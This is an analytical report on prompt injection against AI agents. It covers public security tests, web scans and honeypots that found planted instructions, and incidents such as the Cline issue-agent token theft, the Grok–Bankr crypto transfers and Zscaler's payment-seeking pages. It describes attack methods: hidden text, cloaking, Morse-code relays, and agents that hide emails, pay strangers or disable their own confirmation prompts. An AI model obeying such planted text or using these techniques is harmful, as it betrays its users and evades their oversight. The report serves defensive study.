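# Prompt Injection by Criminals and What Public Security Tests Show About It

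## Prompt injection, security tests and the attackers who may be missing

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that can act through tools. An agent can read mail, browse the web, run code or make payments, and an attacker who controls its next step can use those abilities. Most of what the public knows about prompt injection comes from researchers, AI companies and paid competitors, who have published many working methods. Criminals have published almost none, and they have good reason to keep a working method secret.

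The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) brought it to a wide audience. Willison (2025) credits the term to a pseudonymous post published four months before that article. The post's author wondered whether services built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, had an equivalent of SQL injection, a long-known attack on databases.

### How data turns into a command

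An agent runs in a loop. A program gives the model a prompt, a single run of text that contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The model then generates more text. If that text includes a tool's name and arguments, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer for the user. By the second turn, the prompt may contain an email or web page that a stranger wrote, in the same run of text as the user's request.

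*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares prompt injection to a weakness in the old telephone network, which carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a box on a web form. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the contents of the field as a command.

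Language models have no place for a wall between instructions and data, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates tokens to obey from tokens to read. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions or put tags around outside text. Both make the attack harder, but neither guarantees protection. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider with fewer privileges can trick it into misusing its own. Fortune (2025) also quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

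Filtering out malicious text is also difficult because the text alone does not show whether it is an attack. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe a document with a line asking the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That line is content to describe if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate instruction if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

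### Direct injection, indirect injection and a separate subject

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the model's input. In a harmless early example that Willison reproduced, GPT-3 received a prompt to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and produce a joke phrase, which the model did. People who do this mostly attack their own sessions, to get around a developer's restrictions or read the developer's hidden instructions.

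In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in outside content, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, and an agent reads it while working for someone else, who becomes the victim. The idea comes from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. They tried it on Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion engines and applications of their own, and showed that an attacker with no access to a system could steer it remotely. They also sorted the ways a payload, meaning the attacker's text as it stands in the content, can reach the model. Some payloads sit on a page until a search retrieves them, some arrive by email, and some are pasted in by users who copy them without looking. A short payload can also direct the model to fetch a longer one. Greshake and colleagues observed that this attack takes little skill, money or knowledge of the model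 compared with other attacks on machine-learning systems, which could make it attractive to people who attack for profit.

Criminals' use of AI models as hacking tools is a separate subject from prompt injection, though news coverage often confuses the two. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from several organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations, including an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, as CyberScoop reported. In cases like these, the criminal is the user, and the agent does what its user asks. They show that criminals are comfortable with agents, but they are not evidence that anyone hijacks other people's agents.

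### One planted email, step by step

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from a public competition that shows the whole sequence of an attack without harming anyone. A user asks an agent to check the inbox for anything urgent, and the agent calls its mail tool, which returns several messages. One is a genuine reminder about a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing, but its body contains a payload asking for the reminder to be marked as read and left out of the summary. If the attack works, the agent calls the mail tool again to mark the reminder as read, then summarizes everything else. The user doesn't notice the omission and misses the deadline.

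That sequence doesn't look like a break-in, because the agent used a tool it had permission to use on an account it had permission to open. A log of the tool calls would reveal the attack, but such logs are long and few users read them. Most users judge the agent by its final message, which the attacker has also shaped. Dziemian and colleagues call this concealment. It also affects counts of attacks, because victims don't report attacks they haven't noticed.

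To use prompt injection for crime, an attacker needs a channel that the agent reads, an instruction that it will follow, a tool that can do damage, and a way to profit from the damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the channel a "source" and the tool a "sink", terms from ordinary security engineering. In the email scenario, anybody can send the agent an email, but the agent's tool can do little damage. Hardly anyone earns money when a stranger misses a deadline, except perhaps a rival bidder who knows about the contract. Profiting becomes easier if the agent has a payment tool, or access to passwords and a way to send them out.

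Defenders can act on any of the four. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT has been manipulated into passing on information from a conversation, a separate mechanism either blocks the transmission or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation. This prevents the tool from being used silently even when the injected instruction has worked. The human check can also fail. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarises attacks by the researcher Johann Rehberger in which the payload led a coding agent to edit its own settings so that it no longer asked before running commands.

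Security tests mostly measure the second requirement, the instruction. The organiser of a competition supplies the channel and the tool, and prize money takes the place of criminal profit. A competitor who has solved the hardest technical part may therefore still have more to do before they could make money from a crime.

### Security tests, threat models and success rates

A security test is any organised attempt to attack a system with the consent of its owner or of an organiser. Several kinds are in use:

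- A benchmark runs a fixed set of tasks and payloads against any model, which makes results easy to repeat.
- In red-teaming, a developer's staff or hired specialists attack the system and look for whatever works.
- Automated red-teaming gives that job to a trained model, as in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), where the company used reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent.
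- A public competition invites outsiders to attack the same set of targets for prizes.
- A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws in a live product.

Independent researchers such as Rehberger work alongside these schemes. In August 2025 he published a report a day on flaws in AI tools, after giving vendors time to fix them. According to Willison, an alarming number of the flaws were still unfixed when that time ran out.

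Benchmarks go out of date fastest, because their payloads are fixed while real attackers adapt their methods to the target. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives this as the reason for running competitions in addition to benchmarks. Benchmarks can also cover a narrower range of attacks than their size suggests. Chang and colleagues classified the contents of nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the payload is visible to the user and whether it takes effect only once some condition is met. Most of the benchmarks covered only a small part of the possibilities. Even together, they had no test for 13% of the possible pairings of categories.

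Every test has a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, controls and wants. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a job applicant who wants a better score from an automated screener. The applicant has full control over a PDF and knows that employers use such screeners, but cannot see or query the one in question. By contrast, the attacker in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe controls one passage in one outside source, but reads the entire conversation beforehand and knows the exact tool call to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues point out that real attackers seldom know so much, and they treat their results as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. This is reasonable as far as the attacker's information goes, but the bound may not hold for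 skill, since someone better than all 464 entrants could exceed it with the same information.

Tests usually report an attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try a payload as often as they liked, then submit it for judging when it seemed to work. Dziemian and colleagues count every try, which gives 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Dividing the same successes by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. OpenAI reports that one payload from outside researchers worked 50% of the time in testing when the user made a particular request. Each attempt in that test was a repeat run of a finished attack, whereas the 3.2% rate includes all the failed drafts. A criminal can draft in private and send only the finished version, so neither competition figure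 is the chance that a criminal's email will work.

### Two records, neither a random sample

Security tests cover only attackers who agree to reveal their methods. The other source of evidence, observation in the wild (outside tests and researchers' demonstrations), covers only attacks that somebody detects. A skilled attacker who stays out of competitions and avoids detection appears in neither. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the observed cases differ systematically from the cases the conclusion is about.

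People who study other kinds of computer crime also face this difficulty. *Attackers reveal their arsenal*, a 2024 study of adversarial techniques, draws on a catalogue of methods that experts identified and reported after attacks, and it warns that attackers may have used others that nobody detected. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that two widely used sets of incident statistics, from Verizon and Mandiant, sample different kinds of events. Counts also depend on how prompt injection is defined. Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real resumes, but more than 90% of these contained only hidden data, such as lists of skills, and no explicit instruction, so a definition that requires an instruction would exclude them.

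How much can anyone infer from these two records about the number and skill of criminal attackers, for a given threat model and kind of agent? There are two competing hypotheses.

One concern is that public tests miss the most capable attackers, those far more likely than the typical attacker to succeed against a given agent. A method that reliably robs agents is worth money only while it works, and entering it in a competition reveals it to developers who will try to block it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) lists among its limitations that sophisticated attackers may succeed and never disclose it. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition results, so the absence of a few others could matter too, though this doesn't show that any such experts are missing.

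The rival hypothesis is that the attacks in public tests are already far more skilled than those criminals use. When Google searched an archive of the public web in 2026, it found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts at self-promotion, with little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published the year before. The security company Proofpoint says in *Notes from Underground* that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection comes from research and speculation, and guesses that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still makes them money. Proofpoint has also seen injection tools for sale on closed forums, so the guess may not hold for long. Google's search also started from known phrases and used an archive that leaves out most social media. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which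 means deceiving people with a plausible story, and a search for stock phrases could easily miss such attacks.

Both hypotheses can be true, because they concern different people. The typical criminal may be much less skilled than the typical competitor, while a few quiet specialists are more skilled than anyone else. Finding many clumsy attacks therefore supports the second hypothesis but barely weakens the first, because advanced attacks would be absent from the record whether nobody was making them or their makers were good at hiding. Evidence about the specialists has to come from elsewhere, such as the discovery that criminals were already using a flaw when researchers reported it, or a forum seller whose products work better than the winning entries in a competition.

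## Planted instructions found by web scans and honeypots

The public web is the easiest place to look for other people's prompt injections, because anyone can download a large part of it. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, publishes a snapshot of two to three billion pages every month. Google searched several of these snapshots for a study published in April 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) covers about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Both teams were looking for a tiny number of planted instructions in far more text than they could practically have a language model read.

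### How a scan finds a payload

Both teams therefore began with a list of phrases. Google searched for common ones, such as those telling a model to disregard its instructions or addressing any AI that reads the page. Early trials mostly found research papers, teaching material and security blogs that quoted the phrases to explain them. Google then had its Gemini model judge the purpose of the suspicious text on each matching page and whether it seemed out of place there, and people reviewed the results.

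Khodayari and colleagues collected phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in synonyms to expand the list to 3,963. These phrases matched 27,860 passages in the Common Crawl data. The team grouped the matches, read the surrounding text, opened representative pages in a browser, and kept 12,075 matches (43%). They also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan internet addresses and so find servers that no web page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

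Only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common the practice is, because the other two searches returned only machines that already matched. In Common Crawl, instances appeared on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, and on 285 hosts, about 11 in every million.

The only figure Google gave is a 32% relative rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no total, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

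### What the planted text asks for

Most of the planted instructions Google found were harmless or self-serving. Some were jokes meant to change an AI's tone, while others were meant to add context to its summaries or get it to recommend the page owner's business. Others were meant to keep AI agents away, including one that directed them to a page of text that never finishes loading. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some of these were instructions to collect credentials and send them to an email address. Google judged that the data-theft example it published was a website author's experiment, and that the file-deletion command was unlikely to work.

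Khodayari and colleagues sorted their instances by apparent aim, allowing more than one aim for each:

| Apparent aim | What the text asks for | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Mostly random or endless output, sometimes a destructive command | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting data | No copying of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | A telltale word or action that gives an AI away | 3,096 | 245 |
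| Unclear | A new task with no obvious purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation | Praise, citations, links or a good review | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | The system's hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

The share of instances that counts as malicious depends heavily on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, reputation manipulation and data theft as offensive. Together these make up 58% to 68% of the instances, depending on how far the labels overlap. But nearly all the disruption consists of requests for gibberish, and a site owner who wants to stop programs from copying the site has as much reason to plant one as a vandal does. Counting only data theft and destructive commands leaves at most 170 instances, or about 1%.

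The number of instances is also a poor measure of how many people are involved. The team found 363 templates, of which 54 account for 95% of all cases. One template, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, an instruction for the model to repeat a fixed string forever, appears about once on each of 1,018 hosts. That looks more like shared software or one operator's default setting than a thousand separate decisions.

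In the Common Crawl data, 81% of the instances came from the sites' own operators. Only 220, under 2%, came from users in places such as comments and forums. A criminal who wanted to reach other people's agents would have good reason to use comments, because they put a payload on a site that agents already visit.

Most of these texts are also old. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had copied a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. This is partly because a snapshot is more likely to include a page that stays up for a year than a scam page that disappears after a weekend.

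### Payloads written for money

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026, drawing on telemetry, the data that the company's security systems collect. The paper describes one page with a clear criminal purpose. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and its hidden text told an AI advertisement reviewer that the advert had already passed its checks.

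The page contained 24 attempts to deliver this message. Some copies were invisible because the text had zero size, matched the background or was placed far off the screen. Others were in code or in several languages. A script assembled one copy after a delay, so that a scanner reading only the original page would miss it.

An attacker could profit from prompt injection in this scheme because the reviewer has to read the page and can approve the advert, and approval brings the scam more customers. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad reviewer in actual use.

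This is the most elaborate attack in any of these web studies, but it doesn't look like the work of a capable attacker. The author labelled the methods in the page's code, much as a tutorial would, and tried one disguise after another. Someone who had tested which disguise worked on the reviewer would have little need for the others, unless the advert had to get past several different reviewers.

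Unit 42 counted 22 techniques across its cases. The most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), destruction of data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 rates severity by the author's intent rather than the chance of success, so a single hidden line asking an AI to delete its database counts as critical. Khodayari and colleagues found destructive commands in only about 1% of their cases. Plain visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, while Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of their instances were invisible to human readers. Differences this large suggest that the results depend heavily on which pages are chosen and how instances are counted.

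The security company Forcepoint searched live websites for four phrases and found the ten payloads that Sewani describes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Two of them are meant to get money. One gives step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 PayPal transfer, and the other uses a page's metadata to steer agents to a donation link. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that Zscaler, another security company, found sites that try to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

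Sewani treats all ten as weapons, but several have a more innocent explanation:

- One asks for a secret key but also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag". In hacking contests, a flag is the hidden string that players have to find, so this may be a puzzle author's defence against players who use AI.
- One imitates an internal control code of an AI company, in a comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani suspects that the label is a disguise, but it could simply be true.
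- One asks for the page's author to get credit in any summary, and for the word "cows" to appear repeatedly.

Sewani also argues that templates shared between sites suggest organised tooling, but people copying a joke or a trick from one another would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint studies and concludes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

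Adding up the cases from different reports would count some twice. The site with the $5,000 request is also on Unit 42's list. Another of Forcepoint's payloads sends users to a particular website and then tells the model to stop. Khodayari and colleagues found a template of the same form 1,262 times, all on one host, and that host may well be the same site.

### Headers, email and job applications

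In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined the lines of technical information that a server sends with a page, which browsers don't display. In 217 million responses from Common Crawl, she found 7,959 sites whose headers had text aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Her company, Signals Corps, also read the llms.txt files, which are text files meant for language models, of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts.

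These numbers seem to conflict with those of Khodayari and colleagues, who counted header injections on 1,640 hosts. But at least 1,355 of those hosts must have come from Censys and Shodan, because the team found only 285 hosts of any kind in Common Crawl. They also counted every phrase match in a header as an injection, reasoning that such wording has no ordinary use there.

Companies that filter email can search it for planted instructions, which outsiders can't do. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The links, often behind buttons for summarising a page, open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to publicly available tools that their makers market as a way to get more mentions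 from AI. All the cases involved real businesses rather than hackers or scammers.

We can learn little about payloads in the text of emails from a review of links to AI assistants. Such a review would have missed the message in the earlier example that hid a contract reminder from its reader, because that message contained no such link.

Job applications are a private channel, and the data from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with a rate of up to one resume in a thousand, even counting only hidden injections with an explicit instruction. The rate for web pages is eight in a million. Unlike most people who plant instructions on websites, an applicant who hides text has a particular reader in mind and a job to gain. A phrase search for the usual commands would have found fewer than one in ten of the cases that the researchers counted in the resumes.

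Social media remains a large gap. Google says that prompt injections have appeared there too, but it left them for a separate study.

### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any connection to it is worth examining. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers. The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses over 84 days, from June to September 2026. About 79% of the interactions were only requests for the software version or details of the available models, and most of the prompts were simple tests, such as sums or requests to repeat a word.

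Some visitors tried to extract credentials, run cryptocurrency-mining software or get the model to use tools for reading and writing files. In 27 requests, they tried to plant instructions that would make a model ask its users for Bitcoin. Another visitor tried to create a model with a built-in instruction to send user data to an outside address. The address used a domain reserved for examples, where nobody could have collected the data, so the visitor was probably running a test script.

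Elzer and colleagues saw direct prompt injection but no indirect prompt injection. The second result was almost inevitable because their decoys waited for strangers to connect, whereas indirect injection works by leaving text where an agent will later read it. To catch indirect injection, a decoy would have to act like a victim, with a mailbox, a browser and apparent access to money.

In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) imitated a wider range of AI services on one server for eight weeks. Of the 2,342 addresses that contacted it, 71% sent only one request. But three sources sent 601 requests carrying a program designed to steal passwords and access keys for cloud and AI services. An expanded version appeared three days after the first, so somebody was developing it.

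This was serious work aimed at AI systems, but it didn't use prompt injection. The decoy imitated LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models and has a feature that can run any command specified in a request. The attackers only needed to reach that feature, which they could do without manipulating a model. While such openings exist, thieves who want AI access keys have less reason to master prompt injection. Hammouchi and Lenzini do not generalise from their results, because one server over eight weeks can't represent attackers as a whole.

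Honeypots are also more likely to miss skilled attackers. Both teams' honeypots used prepared answers or simple rules instead of a real model, so a visitor could expose them by asking a question that required reasoning. Hammouchi and Lenzini accept this weakness because it affects only the most capable visitors, but it makes it hard to tell whether those visitors were absent or just went unrecorded.

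Attackers can automate the check as well. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes an AI hacking agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and 19% of the time without them. Another research team let its agents skip any machine they suspected was a decoy.

### Whether the payloads work

A web scan records the text on a page but not what an agent does after reading it, so Khodayari and colleagues tested some of the prompts they found. They picked 100 different prompts, each on a real page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received each page in four formats, which gave 5,200 runs. The planted text succeeded in 81 of those runs, an attack success rate of 1.6%.

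When the researchers stripped a page down to plain text, the success rate was 3.9%, and it reached 8% for the smallest models. With the HTML left in, it was 1.1%. The HTML shows that a passage was hidden, which gives the model a reason to distrust it, whereas in plain text the same passage looks like part of the article. Part of the difference arose because about a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly when the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

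These rates can't be applied directly to agents with tools. The models only wrote summaries, and a successful injection often produced only a silly answer. The prompts also came from the phrase search, so the experiment measures how well models resist the kind of payload such a search finds. A better payload might succeed much more often, and a more cautious agent might resist even the ones tested.

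### Why phrase searches find crude attacks

The phrases on a search list come from published attacks. AI developers read those attacks too, and they train their models to resist the wordings and build filters to catch them. An attacker who tests a payload before using it will tend to drop the familiar phrases because they fail, and end up with wording that isn't on the list. A phrase search is therefore less likely to find attackers who adapt more carefully to their targets.

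This effect can be strong. Suppose the web contains 1,000 crude payloads and 100 skilled ones, and a search finds 80% of the crude ones but only 2% of the skilled ones. The search would return 800 crude payloads and two skilled ones, so skilled attacks would make up about 0.25% of the results, compared with about 9% of all the payloads on the web.

The findings of Khodayari and colleagues show this problem. They report that 99% of their instances are direct commands for the model to abandon its task, with little sign of subtle persuasion, and they suggest that defenders look for such commands first. But their search list was built largely from commands of this kind, so the search was bound to find them. They acknowledge that their results describe only the cases they collected, and that the web may also hold disguised or indirect manipulation. Google's second step could add to the bias, because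 Gemini looked for text that seemed out of place. A payload that fitted naturally into its page could pass as ordinary content even if it contained a listed phrase.

An attacker can also keep a site out of the Common Crawl archive by using a short text file to ask crawlers to stay away, a request Common Crawl honors. Alternatively, a server can show the payload to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, which is known as cloaking. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 instances in ordinary page elements were gone. The owners might have edited the pages, or the servers might have been showing automated visitors something else. The researchers reloaded pages in a normal browser and checked them by hand, but this would not reveal a payload shown only to AI agents.

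The scans could also miss instructions written in languages other than English or placed inside images, because Google drew its pages from the English-speaking web and Khodayari and colleagues searched only text.

### The traces a large campaign would leave

However, a thief who plants payloads on web pages can't control which agents will visit, so the scheme needs either many pages or very popular ones, and every copy is another chance for somebody to notice. A payload that steals money or data also has to send it somewhere, so investigators can search for the payment address or web domain even if the payload's wording changes each time. Victims who lose money also complain to their banks.

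Planting instructions on more pages makes discovery much more likely. If each page independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered, the chance that someone finds at least one of *n* pages is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 2% for 20 pages, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Disguises don't always prevent discovery. Unit 42 found the advertisement page even though its author had used invisible text, codes and delayed scripts.

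The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that each page has an independent chance of being detected. If all 5,000 pages use the same cloaking, a crawler that sees the harmless version of one will see the harmless version of all. More pages then don't make the crawler more likely to detect the campaign, and discovery depends on the payment trail and the victims. Anyone stealing on a large scale still runs a substantial risk of being discovered in those ways, so the lack of any sign of a large, skilled campaign on the open web is reasonable evidence that there wasn't one when these scans took place.

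However, that evidence is getting old. Khodayari and colleagues used a snapshot from October 2025, and Google's comparison ended in February 2026. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because agents can now do more for an attacker and criminals can automate more of the work.

The reply also applies only to large campaigns. An attacker who studies one company's agent and sends it a dozen well-written emails leaves nothing on the web for a crawler to find. If the agent hides what it has done, the company may not find anything either.

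## Recorded attacks on deployed agents

Evidence that a working agent obeyed a planted instruction has to come from victims, investigators who reconstruct the attack, or attackers who describe what they did. In two well-documented cases from 2026, text from an outsider led someone else's agent to do real damage. One agent gave an attacker the means to publish software in a company's name, and the other moved cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000. News reports and databases often list other cases, but in most of them the agent didn't obey, or nobody has shown that it did.

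### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an AI coding assistant whose developers share its code on GitHub, a site where programmers work on software together. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, to sort incoming issues (bug reports and requests). Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent could run shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

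The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an issue title could lead to Cline's publishing tokens, the secret keys that allow someone to release software under its name. The agent had no access to those tokens. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that published Cline's nightly test versions, and that job did have them. An attack would take four steps:

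1. The issue title persuades the agent to install a package, which runs the attacker's code.
2. That code fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine files.
3. The code puts altered files in their place.
4. The nightly job loads the altered files, which send the tokens to the attacker.

Only the first step of the attack is prompt injection. Khan tried it on a copy of Cline's repository, and the agent followed the injected instructions every time. He reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times without getting a real answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

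Someone else had used the flaw by then. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name resembled that of GitHub's automation had opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's write-up. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

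The attacker had to wait for the nightly job, which ran at about 02:00 UTC, so Bargury is slightly too early in dating the compromise of the credentials to the moment the issue appeared. The tokens can hardly have been stolen before 29 January. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that his own public cache-poisoning tool can cause. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to have working Cline credentials. The theft therefore almost certainly happened between 29 January and 9 February, and probably no later than 3 February. Neither Cline nor the two researchers have published a log of the theft or of the agent's response to that issue.

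The attacker also appears to have copied Khan's test. Khan's copy of the repository was public, so anyone could read the test issues he wrote there from 2 January. In the issue title, the attacker asked for a package with the same invented name as in those tests, and two people are unlikely to have chosen that name independently. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the exploitation eight days after Khan's disclosure, but that is the date of the unauthorised package. The injection came before the disclosure, so Khan's write-up can't have been its source.

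Khan's publication prompted Cline to replace its tokens, and on 11 February the company assured him that it had replaced them all. But it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public store from which programmers download JavaScript packages. On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the token that still worked to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The security company StepSecurity detected this 14 minutes later, but the release remained available for about eight hours.

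StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the package (The Hacker News, 2026). Automated scanners also download new packages, so fewer than 4,000 developers may have installed it. The package also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that users had not requested. Cline found no other changes and says the attacker took no user data.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Bargury thinks it was a bug bounty hunter, because the package did no harm and the same account had just probed a test repository that another company had set up for bounty hunters. That is plausible, although bounty hunters don't normally keep stolen credentials for two weeks and then push software to thousands of strangers. It is also only an inference that the person who opened the issue in January published the package in February, and Khan qualifies it with "presumably".

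### Thefts through Grok and Bankr

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people who tag it on the social network X. Bankr carries out cryptocurrency trades on instructions posted there. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Nobody at xAI managed Grok's wallet, but a post from Grok's account could trigger spending from it.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft of 4 May 2026. The attacker made sure the wallet held a Bankr membership token, which reportedly expanded the wallet's ability to make transfers. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes the token as a gift from the attacker. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and posted the result, a plain-English order to Bankr's bot. The bot then sent the attacker 3 billion DRB, a little-known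 cryptocurrency.

Grok had only translated a message, and Bankr's bot then treated the translation as an order from the wallet's owner. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's posts to prevent this, but Bankr's developers left out that protection when they rewrote the software.

The evidence for this case is good. Anyone can see the transfer on a public blockchain, Bankr itself attributes it to prompt injection, and reports link the theft to a particular X account. However, the attacker deleted the message before CryptoSlate could examine it, so its exact content is known only second-hand. Bankr says that 80% of the money came back, which leaves $30,000 to $40,000 in dispute. According to BeInCrypto, a group representing DRB holders gave a different account, in which the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details.

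On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets and promised to reimburse the owners. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot and named prompt injection as part of the method. If he is right, the stronger block that Bankr had added after the first theft failed within about two weeks. But this is one outside expert's diagnosis, and Bankr's announcement gave no cause.

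The size of the second loss is uncertain too. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* (2026) puts it at $150,000, while three addresses that SlowMist linked to the attacker held about $440,000. Some of that could have come from other thefts.

An agent can make a strange transfer without being attacked. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* describes a trading bot that sent cryptocurrency worth $250,000 to a stranger because of a coding error. On a blockchain, that transfer would look much like a theft.

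### Zscaler's payment pages

The payment-seeking websites that Zscaler described in July 2026 are the clearest attempt to make money from other people's agents on the open web. One site posed as documentation for a programming library. Its hidden text presented a $3 licence as the fix for an error and gave instructions for paying by card or with 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced ten GitHub repositories, each linked to a similar site, to the same operator.

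The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they are weak evidence that the scheme worked. They were for larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that the operator had used the same address in earlier scams. The page also showed the same payment request to human visitors, so even a payment of exactly 0.0012 ether could have come from a person. The wallet's records don't rule out successful attacks either, because card payments don't appear on a blockchain. Confirming a case would require a matching record from an agent or a complaint from its owner.

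Zscaler tested the pages on an agent it had built with a payment tool and no spending limit, in a closed environment with no real money. The agent made the payment with 4 of the 26 models tried, which shows that the pages could work. This result counts models rather than attempts, so it isn't an attack success rate. Many real agents also have spending limits or ask for confirmation.

The small sums may be deliberate. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker, who directs security research at Zscaler, said that requests for $1 to $5 might avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. Few people would investigate a missing $3. But the operator would need 50,000 payments of that size to earn $150,000, which would give card companies many chances to notice a pattern.

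### Attempts that failed or had no known victim

In July 2025 an attacker got a prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The prompt was an instruction to wipe the user's computer. The attacker first gained control of a release and then used it to deliver the injection, whereas in the Cline attack an injection made a release possible.

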